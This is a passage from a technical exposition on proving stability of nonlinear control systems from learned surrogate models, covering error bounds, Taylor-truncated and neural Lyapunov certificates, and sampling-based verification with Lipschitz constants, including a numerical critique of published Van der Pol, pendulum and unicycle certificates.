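Proving asymptotic stability requires an error bound that shrinks as the state approaches the origin. How fast it must shrink depends on the surrogate's inward speed across the level surfaces of V, which also falls to zero there. If the error falls faster than the inward speed, asymptotic stability carries over to the true system near the origin. If both fall at the same rate, the proof works only if the error bound has the smaller constant factor. If the error falls more slowly, the proof fails, and the true equilibrium may be unstable.

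### Proportional error bounds

Take a linear surrogate f̂(x) = Ax with V = xᵀPx and AᵀP + PA = −Q, as before, and suppose that the error satisfies the proportional bound

‖f(x) − f̂(x)‖ ≤ γ‖x‖.

With γ‖x‖ in place of ε, the perturbation inequality becomes

∇V·f ≤ −λmin(Q)‖x‖² + 2λmax(P)‖x‖·γ‖x‖ = −(λmin(Q) − 2λmax(P)γ)‖x‖².

Both terms are now quadratic in the distance, so the margin no longer loses to the error near the origin. V decreases at every state except the origin if

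γ < λmin(Q)/(2λmax(P)).

The origin of the true system is then exponentially stable, and every sublevel set on which the error bound holds lies in its region of attraction.

For the damped oscillator with Q = I, λmax(P) is 1.809 and the limit on γ is 0.276. The estimate for its trajectories becomes

‖x(t)‖ ≤ 1.618‖x(0)‖e^(−(0.276 − γ)t).

The constant bound left a residual of 5.854ε in this estimate. A proportional error leaves none and only slows the convergence.

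The limit on γ depends on the choice of V. The function V = x₁² + x₁x₂ + x₂² has derivative exactly −V along the oscillator. If we compare this decrease with the length of the gradient at each state, V proves stability for any γ below 0.433. The eigenvalue formula gives only 0.167 for the same function, because it combines the weakest decrease with the steepest gradient, and these occur in different directions. No choice of V can raise the limit above 0.5, because the error 0.5x has γ = 0.5 and cancels the damping, so the oscillator swings forever.

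In discrete time, if the surrogate shrinks √(xᵀPx) by a factor ρ < 1 at each step, the corresponding condition is γ < (1 − ρ)√(λmin(P)/λmax(P)).

If the error f − f̂ is zero at the origin and has Lipschitz constant γ, it satisfies the proportional bound ‖f(x) − f̂(x)‖ ≤ γ‖x‖. We cannot get γ from a constant error bound, however small, because such a bound does not limit the slope of the error. A fitted network is also usually slightly nonzero at the origin. If we know that the true equilibrium is there, we can subtract f̂(0) from the network, which at most doubles a constant error bound elsewhere. Some methods estimate proportional bounds from data. *Data-driven Model Predictive Control* (2025) proves asymptotic stability despite approximation errors for controllers that use fitted models.

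### Vanishing errors that destabilize the origin

An error bound proportional to the distance from the origin, even with a tiny constant, is too weak if the surrogate's restoring term is weaker than linear. Let f̂(x) = −x³ and f(x) = εx − x³ with ε > 0. The error εx vanishes at the origin, and the surrogate is asymptotically stable. But with V = x², the Lie derivative along the true system is 2εx² − 2x⁴, which is positive for 0 < |x| < √ε. Trajectories that start near the origin move away from it and converge to √ε or −√ε. For ε = 0.0001 they settle 0.01 from the origin, which may be good enough in practice, but the origin is unstable for every positive ε.

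The surrogate's inward speed here is |x|³, so the error has to be smaller than that. More generally, if the inward speed is at least μ‖x‖^c and the error is at most k‖x‖^q, then V decreases wherever k‖x‖^q < μ‖x‖^c. For q > c, this inequality holds at all distances from the origin below (μ/k)^(1/(q−c)). For q = c, it holds everywhere if k < μ. For q < c, it fails close to the origin however small k is.

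Slow decrease of this kind occurs when the linearization has eigenvalues on the imaginary axis. Consider

dx/dt = xy,  dy/dt = −y − x².

The linear part makes y decay but leaves x unchanged, so trajectories approach a curve close to y = −x², on which dx/dt is approximately −x³. This curve is a *centre manifold*, an invariant set y = h(x) whose dynamics determine whether the full system is stable near the equilibrium. In *Kernel methods for center manifold approximation*, Haasdonk, Hamzi and colleagues (2020) fit an approximation ĥ to simulated trajectories and ask when stability on the approximate manifold implies stability of the full system. When V decreases along the approximate dynamics at a rate proportional to ‖x‖^p, this implication holds if ‖h(x) − ĥ(x)‖ ≤ ε‖x‖^q with q ≥ p and a sufficiently small ε.

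Haasdonk and colleagues point out that their proof fails for q < p, however small the neighbourhood. The system can still be stable in that case. The proof replaces the gradient of V and the sensitivity of the dynamics to y with constants, although both vanish at the origin in this example. With V = x², the proof requires the error in h to be of order 4, but an error of ηx² with η < 1 would be harmless because it changes dx/dt by only ηx³.

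### Stability transfer for Taylor truncations

Cutting off a Taylor series produces an error that vanishes at a known order. Hoyos, Lu and Mou (2026), in *Stability Transfer for Autonomous Systems via Higher-Order Taylor-Truncated Lyapunov Certificates*, turn this into a theorem with an explicit radius. Let f_p be the Taylor polynomial of f of order p at the equilibrium, which we again place at the origin. Let m be an upper bound on the norm of the derivatives of f of order p + 1 on a bounded open region Ω around the origin, including its boundary. Taylor's theorem then bounds the remainder on any ball around the origin inside Ω:

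‖f(x) − f_p(x)‖ ≤ k_p‖x‖^(p+1), with k_p = m/(p+1)!.

The theorem assumes a polynomial V that is zero at the origin and positive elsewhere in Ω, with three properties:

- ∇V(x)·f_p(x) ≤ 0 throughout Ω.
- ∇V(x) ≠ 0 everywhere in Ω except at the origin.
- There are numbers μ > 0, δ > 0 and 0 ≤ c ≤ p + 1 such that −∇V(x)·f_p(x) ≥ μ‖∇V(x)‖‖x‖^c at every state of Ω within δ of the origin.

In this theorem c is an exponent, not a level of V. Dividing the last condition by ‖∇V(x)‖ shows that it requires an inward speed of at least μ‖x‖^c. The perturbation inequality then gives

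∇V·f ≤ ‖∇V‖(−μ‖x‖^c + k_p‖x‖^(p+1)).

For c < p + 1, the right side is negative at every nonzero distance below

(μ/k_p)^(1/(p+1−c)).

The certified radius is the smallest of this number, δ and the distance from the origin to the boundary of Ω. Inside the ball of this radius, V decreases strictly along trajectories of the true system away from the origin, so the origin is asymptotically stable. The ball may extend beyond the region of attraction, but a sublevel set of V gives a safe set inside it. For any positive level below the minimum of V on a slightly smaller sphere, the connected piece of the sublevel set around the origin stays inside that sphere, and every trajectory that starts in that piece converges to the origin. For V = xᵀPx, the minimum on a sphere of radius r is λmin(P)r².

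In the borderline case c = p + 1, the inward speed and the remainder bound are of the same order, so the distance from the equilibrium cancels when they are compared. The theorem then requires μ > k_p, and the certified radius is the smaller of δ and the distance to the boundary. The centre-manifold example shows why the extra condition is necessary. Adding the term kx³ to its first equation gives dx/dt = xy + kx³. The second-order truncation omits this term and is asymptotically stable, with an inward speed of order 3 for a suitable V. On the centre manifold, the full system behaves like dx/dt = (k − 1)x³, so it is stable for k < 1 and unstable for k > 1.

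The theorem also applies when the linearization does not determine stability. For dx/dt = sin x − x, the slope at the origin is zero, and the third-order truncation is −x³/6. With V = x², the decay condition holds with c = 3 and μ = 1/6. The fourth derivative of sin x − x is at most 1 in absolute value, so k₃ = 1/24 and the formula gives a radius of (1/6)/(1/24) = 4.

The bound m must come from knowledge of the true equations or an assumption about them. The theorem therefore suits a known but complicated f simplified to a polynomial. A network fitted to data also has errors in the lower-order terms, which the Taylor remainder doesn't include.

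### A pendulum with tanh damping

Hoyos and colleagues apply the theorem to a pendulum whose friction levels off at high speed:

dθ/dt = ω,  dω/dt = −sin θ − tanh ω.

Its linearization is the damped oscillator. They use V = ½xᵀPx with the oscillator's P and, for p = 3, truncate the acceleration to −θ − ω + θ³/6 + ω³/3. The Lie derivative of V along the truncated system is −½‖x‖² plus fourth-order terms whose sum has absolute value at most ¾‖x‖⁴. Within 0.5 of the origin, this is at most (3/16)‖x‖², so V decreases at a rate of at least (5/16)‖x‖². The gradient of V has norm at most 1.809‖x‖, so the decay condition holds with c = 1 and μ = 0.17, which is slightly less than (5/16)/1.809.

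On the same ball, a numerical maximization gives m ≤ 4.1, and dividing by 4! = 24 gives a k₃ of about 0.17 as well. The formula therefore gives a radius of about 1, but the decay condition was checked only up to δ = 0.5, so the certified radius is 0.5. On a sphere of radius 0.49, the minimum of V is ½ × 0.691 × 0.49² = 0.083. Every trajectory that starts in the set where V < 0.083 converges to the hanging position. The set is an ellipse with half-axes of about 0.49 and 0.30, a small part of the true region of attraction, which extends to the upright equilibria at θ = ±π.

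Searching for a better V enlarges the certified region. Hoyos and colleagues solve a sum-of-squares program for a quadratic V at each of 30 values of δ between 0.5 and 3, and keep the V with the largest certified radius. A larger δ is not always better, because the bounds on the remainder and on the gradient of V also grow with δ. The search gives radii of 0.697 for order 1, 1.020 for order 3 and 1.23 for order 5. At order 5, the best δ is 1.276, with μ = 0.209 and k₅ = 52.789/720 = 0.0733, so the radius is (0.209/0.0733)^(1/5) = 1.23. Each of the 30 programs took about 0.15 seconds.

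Increasing the order further would help little, because the Taylor series of tanh ω diverges for |ω| > π/2. At any order, this method cannot certify a ball with a radius above about 1.57 for this pendulum. The radii also depend on maximizing the derivatives numerically, which could miss the true maximum. At order 5, underestimating m by 10% would make the radius only about 2% too large, but a rigorous certificate would still require a proven bound on m.

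The same method can help choose a controller. Hoyos and colleagues consider the unstable system dx₁/dt = x₂, dx₂/dt = x₁ + x₁³ − 0.1 tanh x₂ + u and require convergence from the state (−0.57, 0.57). They choose u with a linear-quadratic regulator (LQR), a linear controller that minimizes a weighted sum of squared states and inputs for the linearized system. They test 25 input weights between 1 and 100, and the largest for which the theorem certifies the starting state is 21.5. The resulting gain is 16.5% smaller than with a weight of 1. V equals 29.132 at the starting state, just below the certified level of 29.139. Larger weights may also work, but the method could not certify them.

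### Joining a quadratic function to an outer certificate

A learned surrogate often comes with only a constant error bound over the domain and some separate information about the linearization. The region near the equilibrium also needs separate treatment when the equations are exact, because verifiers can flag states arbitrarily close to the equilibrium as potential counterexamples, according to *Verifiable Error Bounds for Physics-Informed Neural Network Solutions* (2026). The usual remedy is to exclude a small ball around the equilibrium. *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions* (2026) notes that this can give practical stability under suitable conditions but "does not establish asymptotic stability of the origin". Proving asymptotic stability requires a second argument inside the ball and a condition that connects the two arguments.

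If the same V works in both regions, the regions only have to overlap. For the oscillator with ε = 0.05 on the unit disc, the constant bound proved that trajectories settle within 0.293 of the origin. Suppose we also know that f(0) = 0, that A is the true linearization, and that the matrix of first derivatives of f has Lipschitz constant M = 1. The error is then at most ½‖x‖², which is the Taylor bound for p = 1, so V decreases for ‖x‖ < 0.276/0.5 = 0.553. By the constant bound, V also decreases for ‖x‖ > 3.618 × 0.05 = 0.181. Together these regions cover the whole disc, so every trajectory that starts within 0.618 of the origin converges to it. With M = 2 and ε = 0.1, however, the inner region ends at 0.276 and the outer one begins at 0.362, so we cannot rule out a trajectory that circles forever in the ring between them.

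A neural Lyapunov function for the outer region usually differs from the quadratic one inside, and the joining condition must then concern sets. *Physics-Informed Neural Network Lyapunov Functions* (2023) first certifies a region V_P ≤ a with the quadratic function V_P = xᵀPx. It then uses an SMT solver to prove two statements about the neural function W:

- W decreases at a rate of at least some fixed positive number wherever c₁ ≤ W(x) ≤ c₂.
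- Every state with W(x) ≤ c₁ satisfies V_P(x) ≤ a.

If the set W ≤ c₂ also does not touch the boundary of the checked domain, it is a region of attraction. Trajectories descend to the level c₁ in finite time and are then in the region where the quadratic function proves convergence. If the second statement fails, some states with W ≤ c₁ lie outside that region. A trajectory might remain among them, so only convergence to the set W ≤ c₁ is certain.

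The quadratic region also needs a check that works at the origin. Write f(x) = Ax + g(x), where g contains the nonlinear terms. A direct check would compare 2xᵀPg(x) with a constant times ‖x‖². Both are zero at the origin, so the solver dReal may return a false counterexample there. *Physics-Informed Neural Network Lyapunov Functions* uses the mean value theorem to replace this check by

2‖P·Dg(x)‖ ≤ r,

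where Dg is the matrix of first derivatives of g and r is slightly less than λmin(Q). At the origin the left side is zero while r stays fixed, so the new margin is largest where the old one vanished. For an inverted pendulum with a linear controller, dReal proved the inequality for all states within a millisecond, which makes the upright position globally exponentially stable. The left side never exceeds about 0.975 in that example, and r is 0.9999.

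Two other papers use quadratic terms near the origin. *Verifiable Error Bounds for Physics-Informed Neural Network Solutions* imposes a condition on the second derivatives of the residual, the amount by which a network fails to satisfy the equation for V. *Region of Attraction Estimate Learning and Verification for Nonlinear Systems* (2025) includes a quadratic term in V that guarantees V decreases near the origin, then verifies the rest of the domain around sampled points.

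These checks use the exact f. If the dynamics are unknown, the inner argument rests on assumptions. *Neural Lyapunov Control of Unknown Nonlinear Systems with Stability Guarantees* assumes that the linearization is known and that there are levels c₁ < c₂ with

{V ≤ c₁} ⊂ excluded ball ⊂ {V ≤ c₂} ⊂ quadratic region of attraction.

The excluded ball lies inside {V ≤ c₂}, so V decreases on the boundary of that set, and trajectories that enter the set cannot leave. The last inclusion then implies that they converge. Without that inclusion, the paper's theorem gives only practical stability.

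The last inclusion is the hardest to justify for an unknown f. Knowing A is enough to prove that some quadratic region of attraction exists, but proving how large it is also requires a bound, such as M, on how fast the derivatives of f change. The quadratic function must also match the controller in use, so if training has changed the controller's slope at the origin, P has to be recomputed for the new linearization.

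### Surrogates that are stable by construction

Instead of fitting a surrogate and then looking for a V, one can define the surrogate so that a given V decreases along it. Pauli and Barreau (2026), in *Joint Learning of Control Lyapunov Functions and Controllers via Stable-by-Design Surrogates*, do this for a system with known equations and a learned controller. Let f be the true dynamics with the controller in place, and let q(x) = ∇V(x)/‖∇V(x)‖ be the unit vector that points outwards across the level surface of V. A second network supplies a required inward speed s(x), which is positive away from the origin. The surrogate is

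f̂(x) = f(x) − q(x)·max(0, q(x)·f(x) + s(x)).

The surrogate equals f wherever the true system already moves inwards at speed s or faster. Elsewhere, the formula adds just enough inward motion to reach s. V therefore decreases along the surrogate's trajectories for every setting of the network weights. Training adjusts V, s and the controller together to reduce the square of the discrepancy e(x) = ‖f(x) − f̂(x)‖.

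Near the origin, the controller is a stabilizing linear feedback plus a correction of order ‖x‖², so the linearization proves exponential stability in some ball. This local result extends to the whole state space if e(x) < s(x) at every state outside a ball from which all trajectories converge to the origin. V then decreases outside the ball, so every trajectory enters it in finite time, and the origin is globally asymptotically stable.

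The discrepancy condition is Lyapunov's inequality in another form, because e < s holds exactly when the true system moves inwards. Suppose s = 1 at some state. If the true system moves inwards at speed 0.3, the discrepancy is 0.7 and the condition holds, but if it moves outwards at speed 0.2, the discrepancy is 1.2 and the condition fails. The surrogate gives training a useful target, but the final check is therefore as hard as checking directly that V decreases along f. If the check fails somewhere outside the ball, global stability remains unproved, although a sublevel set that avoids the failure may still be certifiable.

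Pauli and Barreau did not formally verify the decrease condition. They checked it on a grid over the training domain and found violations only near the origin. These are harmless if they lie within the ball where the linear argument applies, but they do not report its radius. In simulations of two systems, the learned controller converged from all 24 starting points with each of five random seeds. But requiring a large inward speed can lead to large control inputs. On a Van der Pol oscillator, one setting of s gave a median settling time of 6.0 seconds but a peak input of 8,614. Dividing s by 1 + ‖x‖ lowered the peak to 28.7 and raised the settling time to 12.6 seconds.

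*Error bounds on analytic Koopman-based Lyapunov functions* (2026) builds V from truncated series for functions that grow or decay exponentially along trajectories, then looks for a surrogate vector field for which V is exactly a Lyapunov function. A bound on the distance between the surrogate and true fields can then certify a region of attraction. The surrogate field has an equilibrium at the origin, but the field may not exist if a matrix of derivatives is not invertible.

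### Anchored neural Lyapunov functions

The quadratic methods above assume a linearization that is exponentially stable, which excludes systems like dx/dt = −x³. Liu (2026), in *Universal Approximation of Maximal Lyapunov Functions with Anchored Neural Networks*, allows a *homogeneous* leading part instead, meaning a field f_d with f_d(rx) = r^d f_d(x) for every r > 0. The assumption is that f_d is asymptotically stable and that the rest of f is at most L‖x‖^(d+δ) near the origin, with δ > 0. A theorem by Lionel Rosier then provides a homogeneous Lyapunov function V₀ for f_d. Liu multiplies it by a neural correction:

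H(x) = V₀(x)·exp(N(x) − N(0)),

where N is an ordinary network with tanh activations. The correction is always positive and tends to 1 at the origin, so V₀ "anchors" H there. For every choice of weights, H is positive away from the origin and decreases along f in some neighbourhood of it. The size of that neighbourhood depends on the weights.

To check the decrease in a form that does not vanish at the origin, Liu uses the scaled rate

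Φ(x) = ‖x‖^(1−d) ∇log H(x)·f(x).

For the leading part alone and without a neural correction, Φ depends only on the direction of x. Suppose it is at most −η in every direction. Inside a ball of radius ρ, the remainder and the correction can change Φ by at most

β = M_q L ρ^δ + ρ L_G (M_d + L ρ^δ),

where M_q and M_d bound ∇log V₀ and f_d on the unit sphere, and L_G bounds the gradient of N in the ball. If β < η, then H decreases throughout the ball, apart from the origin. A solver checks that Φ is at most some negative constant in the rest of the sublevel set, and that the set does not touch the boundary of the domain.

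For dx/dt = sin x − x with V₀ = x², the leading part is −x³/6 and η = 1/3. Without a neural correction, β = ρ²/60, so the inner ball can have any radius below 4.47. A correction with a gradient of up to 1 reduces this limit to about 1.56.

Because one function covers both regions, which meet at radius ρ, the proof does not need one sublevel set to contain another. If β ≥ η, reducing ρ always helps because β tends to zero with ρ, but the solver must then check states closer to the origin. If the solver finds a violation outside the ball, using a lower level of H may avoid it.

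Liu treats f as known, but the inner bound uses only the size of the remainder, so the remainder could include an unknown model error if that error also vanishes faster than ‖x‖^d. Outside the ball, a constant error bound ε would add ‖x‖^(1−d)‖∇log H(x)‖ε to the scaled rate, and the solver would have to prove the sum is still negative.

Two examples in the paper have formally verified regions of attraction. The first is a model of two connected power generators. dReal verified it in 1,045 seconds with 48 parallel jobs, and α,β-CROWN verified it in 20 seconds on a graphics processor. The second is a system in the plane whose leading part is cubic. Its linearization is zero, and the leading part has no polynomial Lyapunov function, so neither the quadratic method nor a sum-of-squares search for that part could succeed. dReal verified this system in 346 seconds and α,β-CROWN in 53 seconds.

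Liu tested about a million random states of a third, ten-dimensional system. About half lay in the proposed region, and Φ was below −0.01 at all of those. Further samples near the origin and on the boundary of the domain also showed no violation. The paper presents these results as numerical evidence, not a certificate, because formal verification in so many dimensions remains difficult for both programs.

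## Error bounds from samples and a Lipschitz constant

A known linearization can support the proof close to the equilibrium. Farther out, the proof needs an error bound that holds at every state in the domain, but measurements give the error at only finitely many states. A Lipschitz constant limits how much the dynamics can change between samples, which makes it possible to bound the error there too.

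Let K_f and K_f̂ be Lipschitz constants of the true system and the surrogate. Let α be the largest error at any sample, and let the *covering radius* h be the largest distance from any point of the domain to its nearest sample. For a state x with nearest sample y, the triangle inequality gives

‖f(x) − f̂(x)‖ ≤ ‖f(x) − f(y)‖ + ‖f(y) − f̂(y)‖ + ‖f̂(y) − f̂(x)‖ ≤ K_f h + α + K_f̂ h.

So ε = (K_f + K_f̂)h + α is a valid error bound on the whole domain. The data determine α and h, and a program can compute K_f̂ from the network's weights, but K_f has to come from elsewhere. More samples reduce h but not α, so if α alone exceeds the error the proof can tolerate, more sampling will not help.

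The bound is pessimistic because it allows f and f̂ to change in opposite directions between samples, each at its maximum rate. A good surrogate mostly changes along with f. For example, sin θ and its cubic approximation θ − θ³/6 each have Lipschitz constant 1 for |θ| ≤ 1, so K_f + K_f̂ = 2, but their difference has Lipschitz constant 0.04. Using the smaller constant would require knowing the derivatives of f as well as its values.

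### Learning the dynamics, the controller and V

*Neural Lyapunov Control of Unknown Nonlinear Systems with Stability Guarantees* introduced this bound to neural Lyapunov control. Its method has four steps:

1. Fit a network f̂(x, u) to samples of the true dynamics, taken over both states and control inputs.
2. Train a second network V together with a controller u = C tanh(kx + b), starting from an LQR gain. The loss penalizes states where V is negative or increases, and it also penalizes large gradients of V.
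3. Compute a margin β that exceeds M((K_f + K_f̂)h + α), where M is an upper bound on ‖∇V‖.
4. Ask the solver dReal for a state outside a small ball where V ≤ 0 or ∇V·f̂ ≥ −β. If dReal returns one, add it to the training states and go back to step 2.

If dReal finds no such state, then ∇V·f̂ < −β everywhere outside the ball, so by the perturbation inequality V also decreases there along trajectories of the true system.

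The margin must be recomputed every round because M depends on V. Scaling V down does not help, so the gradient penalty is useful only if it flattens the steepest parts of V. Sampling over inputs as well as states lets the controller change between rounds without new measurements.

The method assumes that K_f is known and that the measurements of f are free of noise. It also assumes a known linearization, which it uses inside the excluded ball.

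*Neural Lyapunov Control of Unknown Nonlinear Systems with Stability Guarantees* states the condition ∇V·f̂ < −β for all nonzero states, but ∇V·f̂ approaches zero near the origin, so the condition can hold only outside the excluded ball. The result still holds, because dReal checks the condition only outside the ball and the proof in the paper's appendix needs it only there. The ball's size is less clear. The paper gives 0.2 for the first example below, which is the radius according to its definition of the ball, but its formula for the solver compares 0.2 with the squared distance, which would make the radius about 0.45.

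The paper's theorem guarantees that a suitable V exists, but not that training will find it. A run is certified only if its values of K_f, K_f̂, h, α and M satisfy the inequality in step 3.

### The Van der Pol certificate

The paper's first example is a Van der Pol oscillator without a controller:

dx₁/dt = −x₂,  dx₂/dt = x₁ + (x₁² − 1)x₂.

Trajectories that start inside a certain closed orbit converge to the origin. The surrogate has 100 hidden neurons, and its training data are 9 million points on the square from −1.5 to 1.5 in each coordinate. dReal checks V on the disc of radius 1.2. The reported values are K_f = 3.4599, K_f̂ = 5.197, h = 0.0005, α = 0.0085 and M = 1.249, so the error bound is

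(3.4599 + 5.197) × 0.0005 + 0.0085 = 0.0128.

Multiplying by M gives 0.0160, which is below the margin β = 0.02, so the certificate is valid with these values. It would remain valid for any h up to 0.00087.

However, 9 million points cannot give h = 0.0005 on this square. (The arithmetic in the rest of this subsection is not in the paper, but uses its reported values.) Nine million discs of radius 0.0005 have a total area of 7.07, which is too small to cover the square's area of 9. The reported value is probably half the spacing of a regular grid. A grid of 3,000 by 3,000 points has a spacing of 0.001, so the centre of each cell is 0.0005 from the sides but 0.0007 from the corners, where the samples are.

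Independent random points leave much larger gaps. With a million points per unit of area, a disc of radius r contains no samples with probability about exp(−10⁶πr²). There are roughly 9 million distinct places for such a disc, so the largest empty one has a radius of about 0.0023, at which 9 million times this probability is about 1.

| Layout of the 9 million points | h | Error bound | Margin needed |
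|---|---|---|---|
| As reported | 0.0005 | 0.0128 | 0.0160 |
| Regular grid | 0.0007 | 0.0146 | 0.0183 |
| Independent random points | about 0.0023 | about 0.028 | about 0.035 |

The certificate therefore still holds with grid points but not with random ones. Reaching h = 0.00087 would take about 6 million grid points or at least 70 million random ones.

The descriptions of the sample layout disagree. The main text describes the samples as drawn "uniformly and independently", which suggests random points. The appendix describes data from trajectories, which could leave larger gaps than random points would. *Certifying Lyapunov Stability of Black-Box Nonlinear Systems via Counterexample Guided Synthesis*, a later paper by a different group, describes an evenly spaced 3,000 by 3,000 grid. If the samples did form that grid, the certificate holds by a small margin.

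K_f also depends on the domain. On the disc of radius 1.2, the matrix of first derivatives of f has norm at most 2.66, so 3.4599 is a safe bound there. At the corner (1.5, 1.5) of the sampled square, the norm is more than 5.5. This does not affect the proof, which needs the error bound only on the disc. We can check these norms only because the equations of the Van der Pol oscillator are known.

### The cost of sampling inputs

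The paper's other two examples are an inverted pendulum and a unicycle that follows a circular path. Both have a controller, so the samples must cover two state variables and one input.

| | K_f | K_f̂ | h | α | M | Margin needed | β |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unicycle | 45 | 108 | 0.0001 | 0.007 | 4.43 | 0.0988 | 0.1 |
| Pendulum | 33.2 | 633.8 | 0.00005 | 0.005 | 0.51 | 0.0196 | 0.02 |

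Both certificates pass by about 2% or less. If h is again half the grid spacing, they fail, because the centre of a three-dimensional cell is √3h from the corners, which raises the margins needed to 0.148 and 0.032.

The data sets also probably did not achieve these covering radii. The unicycle's states fill a disc of radius 0.8, and its input ranges from −5 to 5. Covering these states and inputs with balls of radius 0.0001 takes at least 4.8 trillion samples. For the pendulum, whose states fill a disc of radius 4 and whose input ranges from −20 to 20, the minimum is almost 4 quadrillion. The proof needs samples only near the inputs that the final controller chooses, but that still takes at least 64 million samples for the unicycle and 6.4 billion for the pendulum. The paper mentions a "much larger dataset" for measuring α but does not give its size.

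The samples alone have not been shown to justify the last two certificates, but these calculations do not suggest that the Lyapunov functions are wrong. Since the equations are known, the paper could test V on the true dynamics, and it reports that V was valid in all three examples.

In the table, the network's Lipschitz constant K_f̂ makes up 95% of K_f + K_f̂ for the pendulum. The paper proves that a network can approximate f with a Lipschitz constant close to that of f, but the constant computed here is 19 times as large. Halving it would allow h to be 1.9 times as large, which in three dimensions would require about one-seventh as many samples.

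### Bounding the Lie derivative without a surrogate

A surrogate is not essential to this kind of proof. *Certifying Lyapunov Stability of Black-Box Nonlinear Systems via Counterexample Guided Synthesis* bounds the Lie derivative at x directly from the measured velocity f(y) at a nearby sample y:

∇V(x)·f(x) ≤ ∇V(x)·f(y) + ‖∇V(x)‖L‖x − y‖,

where L is a Lipschitz bound for f in the region that contains x and y. If the right side is negative, V decreases at x. The terms α and K_f̂ have disappeared. The bound also uses the actual distance to the sample and the actual gradient at x, instead of their largest values over the domain.

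Dividing by ‖∇V(x)‖ shows that a sample at y can prove that V decreases only at states less than ‖f(y)‖/L from y, and only if the velocity f(y) points inwards across the level surface of V. A few samples therefore cover a large area where the motion is fast and inward, but a uniform margin β requires the same sampling density everywhere, high enough for the places where V decreases most slowly.

The method looks for V and for suitable samples at the same time:

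1. It proposes a quadratic V that is positive and decreases at all samples so far.
2. It divides the domain into triangles (or their higher-dimensional equivalents) with samples at the corners.
3. In each triangle, dReal looks for a state where the bound is nonnegative for every corner. One negative bound is enough to prove decrease, and the nearest corner doesn't always give the best bound.
4. If dReal finds such a state, the method measures f there. If V increases at that state, the method rejects V and proposes another. Otherwise the triangle was too large, and the new sample divides it into smaller ones.

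The search always ends in one of three ways. It finds a Lyapunov function, it finds that no quadratic function fits the samples or that none does so by more than a chosen margin, or it stops because a triangle it cannot settle has become smaller than a chosen limit. The paper also proves that dense enough samples will always verify a correct V on a closed, bounded region that excludes the origin. If the Lie derivative of V is below −μ throughout the region and M bounds the gradient of V, any covering radius below μ/(2ML) is small enough.

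The experiments include the three systems from the 2022 paper, with its trained controllers held fixed, and a steering controller for a car.

| System | Lipschitz bound L | Samples | Time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Van der Pol | 4.632 | 488 | 1.6 s | Proved |
| Car steering | 3.266 | 829 | 7.8 s | Proved |
| Unicycle | 62.17 | 9,825 | 25 s | Proved |
| Pendulum | 12,752 | 78,182 | 55 s | Not proved |

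For the Van der Pol oscillator, the method used 488 samples instead of 9 million and certified a region of about the same size. The triangles range from 0.02 to 0.58 in diameter. Some of the saving comes from using a separate, smaller Lipschitz bound in each triangle where one was available.

The pendulum run stopped because some triangles had shrunk below the limit of 0.000087, although a check against the true equations showed that the proposed V was correct. The controller, u = 20 tanh(−23.3θ − 5.27ω), caused the failure by making L large. In a narrow strip of states, a small change in angle switches the motor from full torque in one direction to full torque in the other. Treating the input as a separate variable, as the 2022 method does, lowers the pendulum's Lipschitz constant to 33.2, but the samples must then cover three dimensions instead of two.

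A larger domain can have the same effect as a steep controller. The paper also tested eight systems in two or three dimensions on balls of radius 1, 5 and 10, excluding a ball of radius 0.1 around the origin. The method found proofs for seven of them at radii 1 and 5, and for four at radius 10. For one polynomial system in the plane, the Lipschitz bound rose from 7.4 at radius 1 to 3,577 at radius 5 and 57,063 at radius 10. The number of samples rose from 1,111 at radius 1 to 92,708 at radius 5, and at radius 10 the run reached its limit of 500,000 samples without a proof.

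Both methods assume we can start the system in any state and measure its velocity there. This is easy in a simulator but can be expensive or dangerous with a real machine, and some states may never occur in normal operation.

### String stability of interconnected systems

In a line of cars, a slight change of speed at the front can grow from car to car until the cars at the back have to stop. A system is *string stable* if disturbances do not grow as they pass along it. Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2025) extend the sampling bound to string stability in *Scalable Synthesis and Verification of String Stable Neural Certificates for Interconnected Systems*.

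Each car, drone or other agent i has its own Lyapunov function V_i, which must satisfy

V_i(x_i+) ≤ Σ_j γ_ij V_j(x_j) + ψ‖d_i‖.

Here d_i is an outside disturbance, and the sum runs over the agent itself and its neighbours. Each agent's weights γ_ij must add up to at most 1 − η, for some η > 0. Let V be the largest V_i and D the largest disturbance. Then V+ ≤ (1 − η)V + ψD, so the effect of the starting state decays and V settles at or below ψD/η. This limit does not depend on the number of agents.

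To transfer the result from a learned model to the true system, Zhou and colleagues measure the model's error on a rectangular grid. If Δ is the vector of grid steps, the error bound for agent i is

ε_i = α_i + ½(K_f + K_f̂)‖Δ‖.

Half the length of Δ is half the diagonal of a grid cell, the correct covering radius. If the agent has a learned controller with Lipschitz constant K_π, the term with Δ is multiplied by 1 + K_π. The theorem then requires the model to satisfy the inequality for V_i with L_Vε_i subtracted from the right side, where L_V is a Lipschitz constant of V_i.

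This condition fails at the equilibrium for much the same reason as the uniform margin β. With all agents at rest and no disturbance, the right side is −L_Vε_i, but V_i is never negative. We can still prove a weaker result by treating the model error as another disturbance. If the model satisfies the original inequality without the extra margin, and the states remain in the sampled domain, then V for the true system settles at or below (ψD + L_Vε)/η, where ε is the largest of the ε_i. This is practical stability, and the bound still does not grow with the number of agents.

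The paper's main practical contribution is reusing certificates. Agents with the same dynamics and the same pattern of neighbours can share one V_i, so the verifier needs to check only one of them. For a line of 50 vehicles, training and verification took about 1,100 seconds, the same as for 10 vehicles. Without reuse, the 50-vehicle run had not finished after four hours. The method also handled 20 drones in about 1,200 seconds and a power grid with 50 inverters in about 1,050 seconds.

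In a simulated line of cars, a slow oscillation in speed of 7 metres per second grew by a factor of up to 4.6 from one car to the next under the original controller. Under the verified controller, the factor was at most 0.993. The paper does not report the grid steps, Lipschitz constants or margins for any of these systems, so we cannot repeat the check we made for the Van der Pol oscillator.

### Why samples cannot establish a Lipschitz constant

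All of these proofs depend on K_f, which no finite set of samples can establish. Let z be any state that is not a sample, and let r be its distance to the nearest sample. Adding a cone-shaped bump of height A and radius r/2, centred at z, to f gives a new function that agrees with f at every sample. Near z, this function has a slope of at least 2A/r − K_f, and A can be as large as we like. Any program given only the samples must produce the same estimate for both functions.

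The steepest slope between two samples is only a lower bound on K_f, and it can be far too low. In the pendulum with the trained controller, the motor can change the angular acceleration by at most 1,067. The slope between two samples at least 0.5 apart therefore never exceeds about 2,150, although the Lipschitz bound is 12,752. Estimating K_f from a grid with this spacing would give a value about six times too small.

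Some methods estimate Lipschitz constants from data, and the black-box paper suggests adding one to its search. But such a method also needs an assumption about how f behaves between samples. For example, if the second derivatives of f are at most C, then the slope between two nearby samples is close to the true derivative. The proof then depends on C instead of K_f, and we cannot establish C from samples either.

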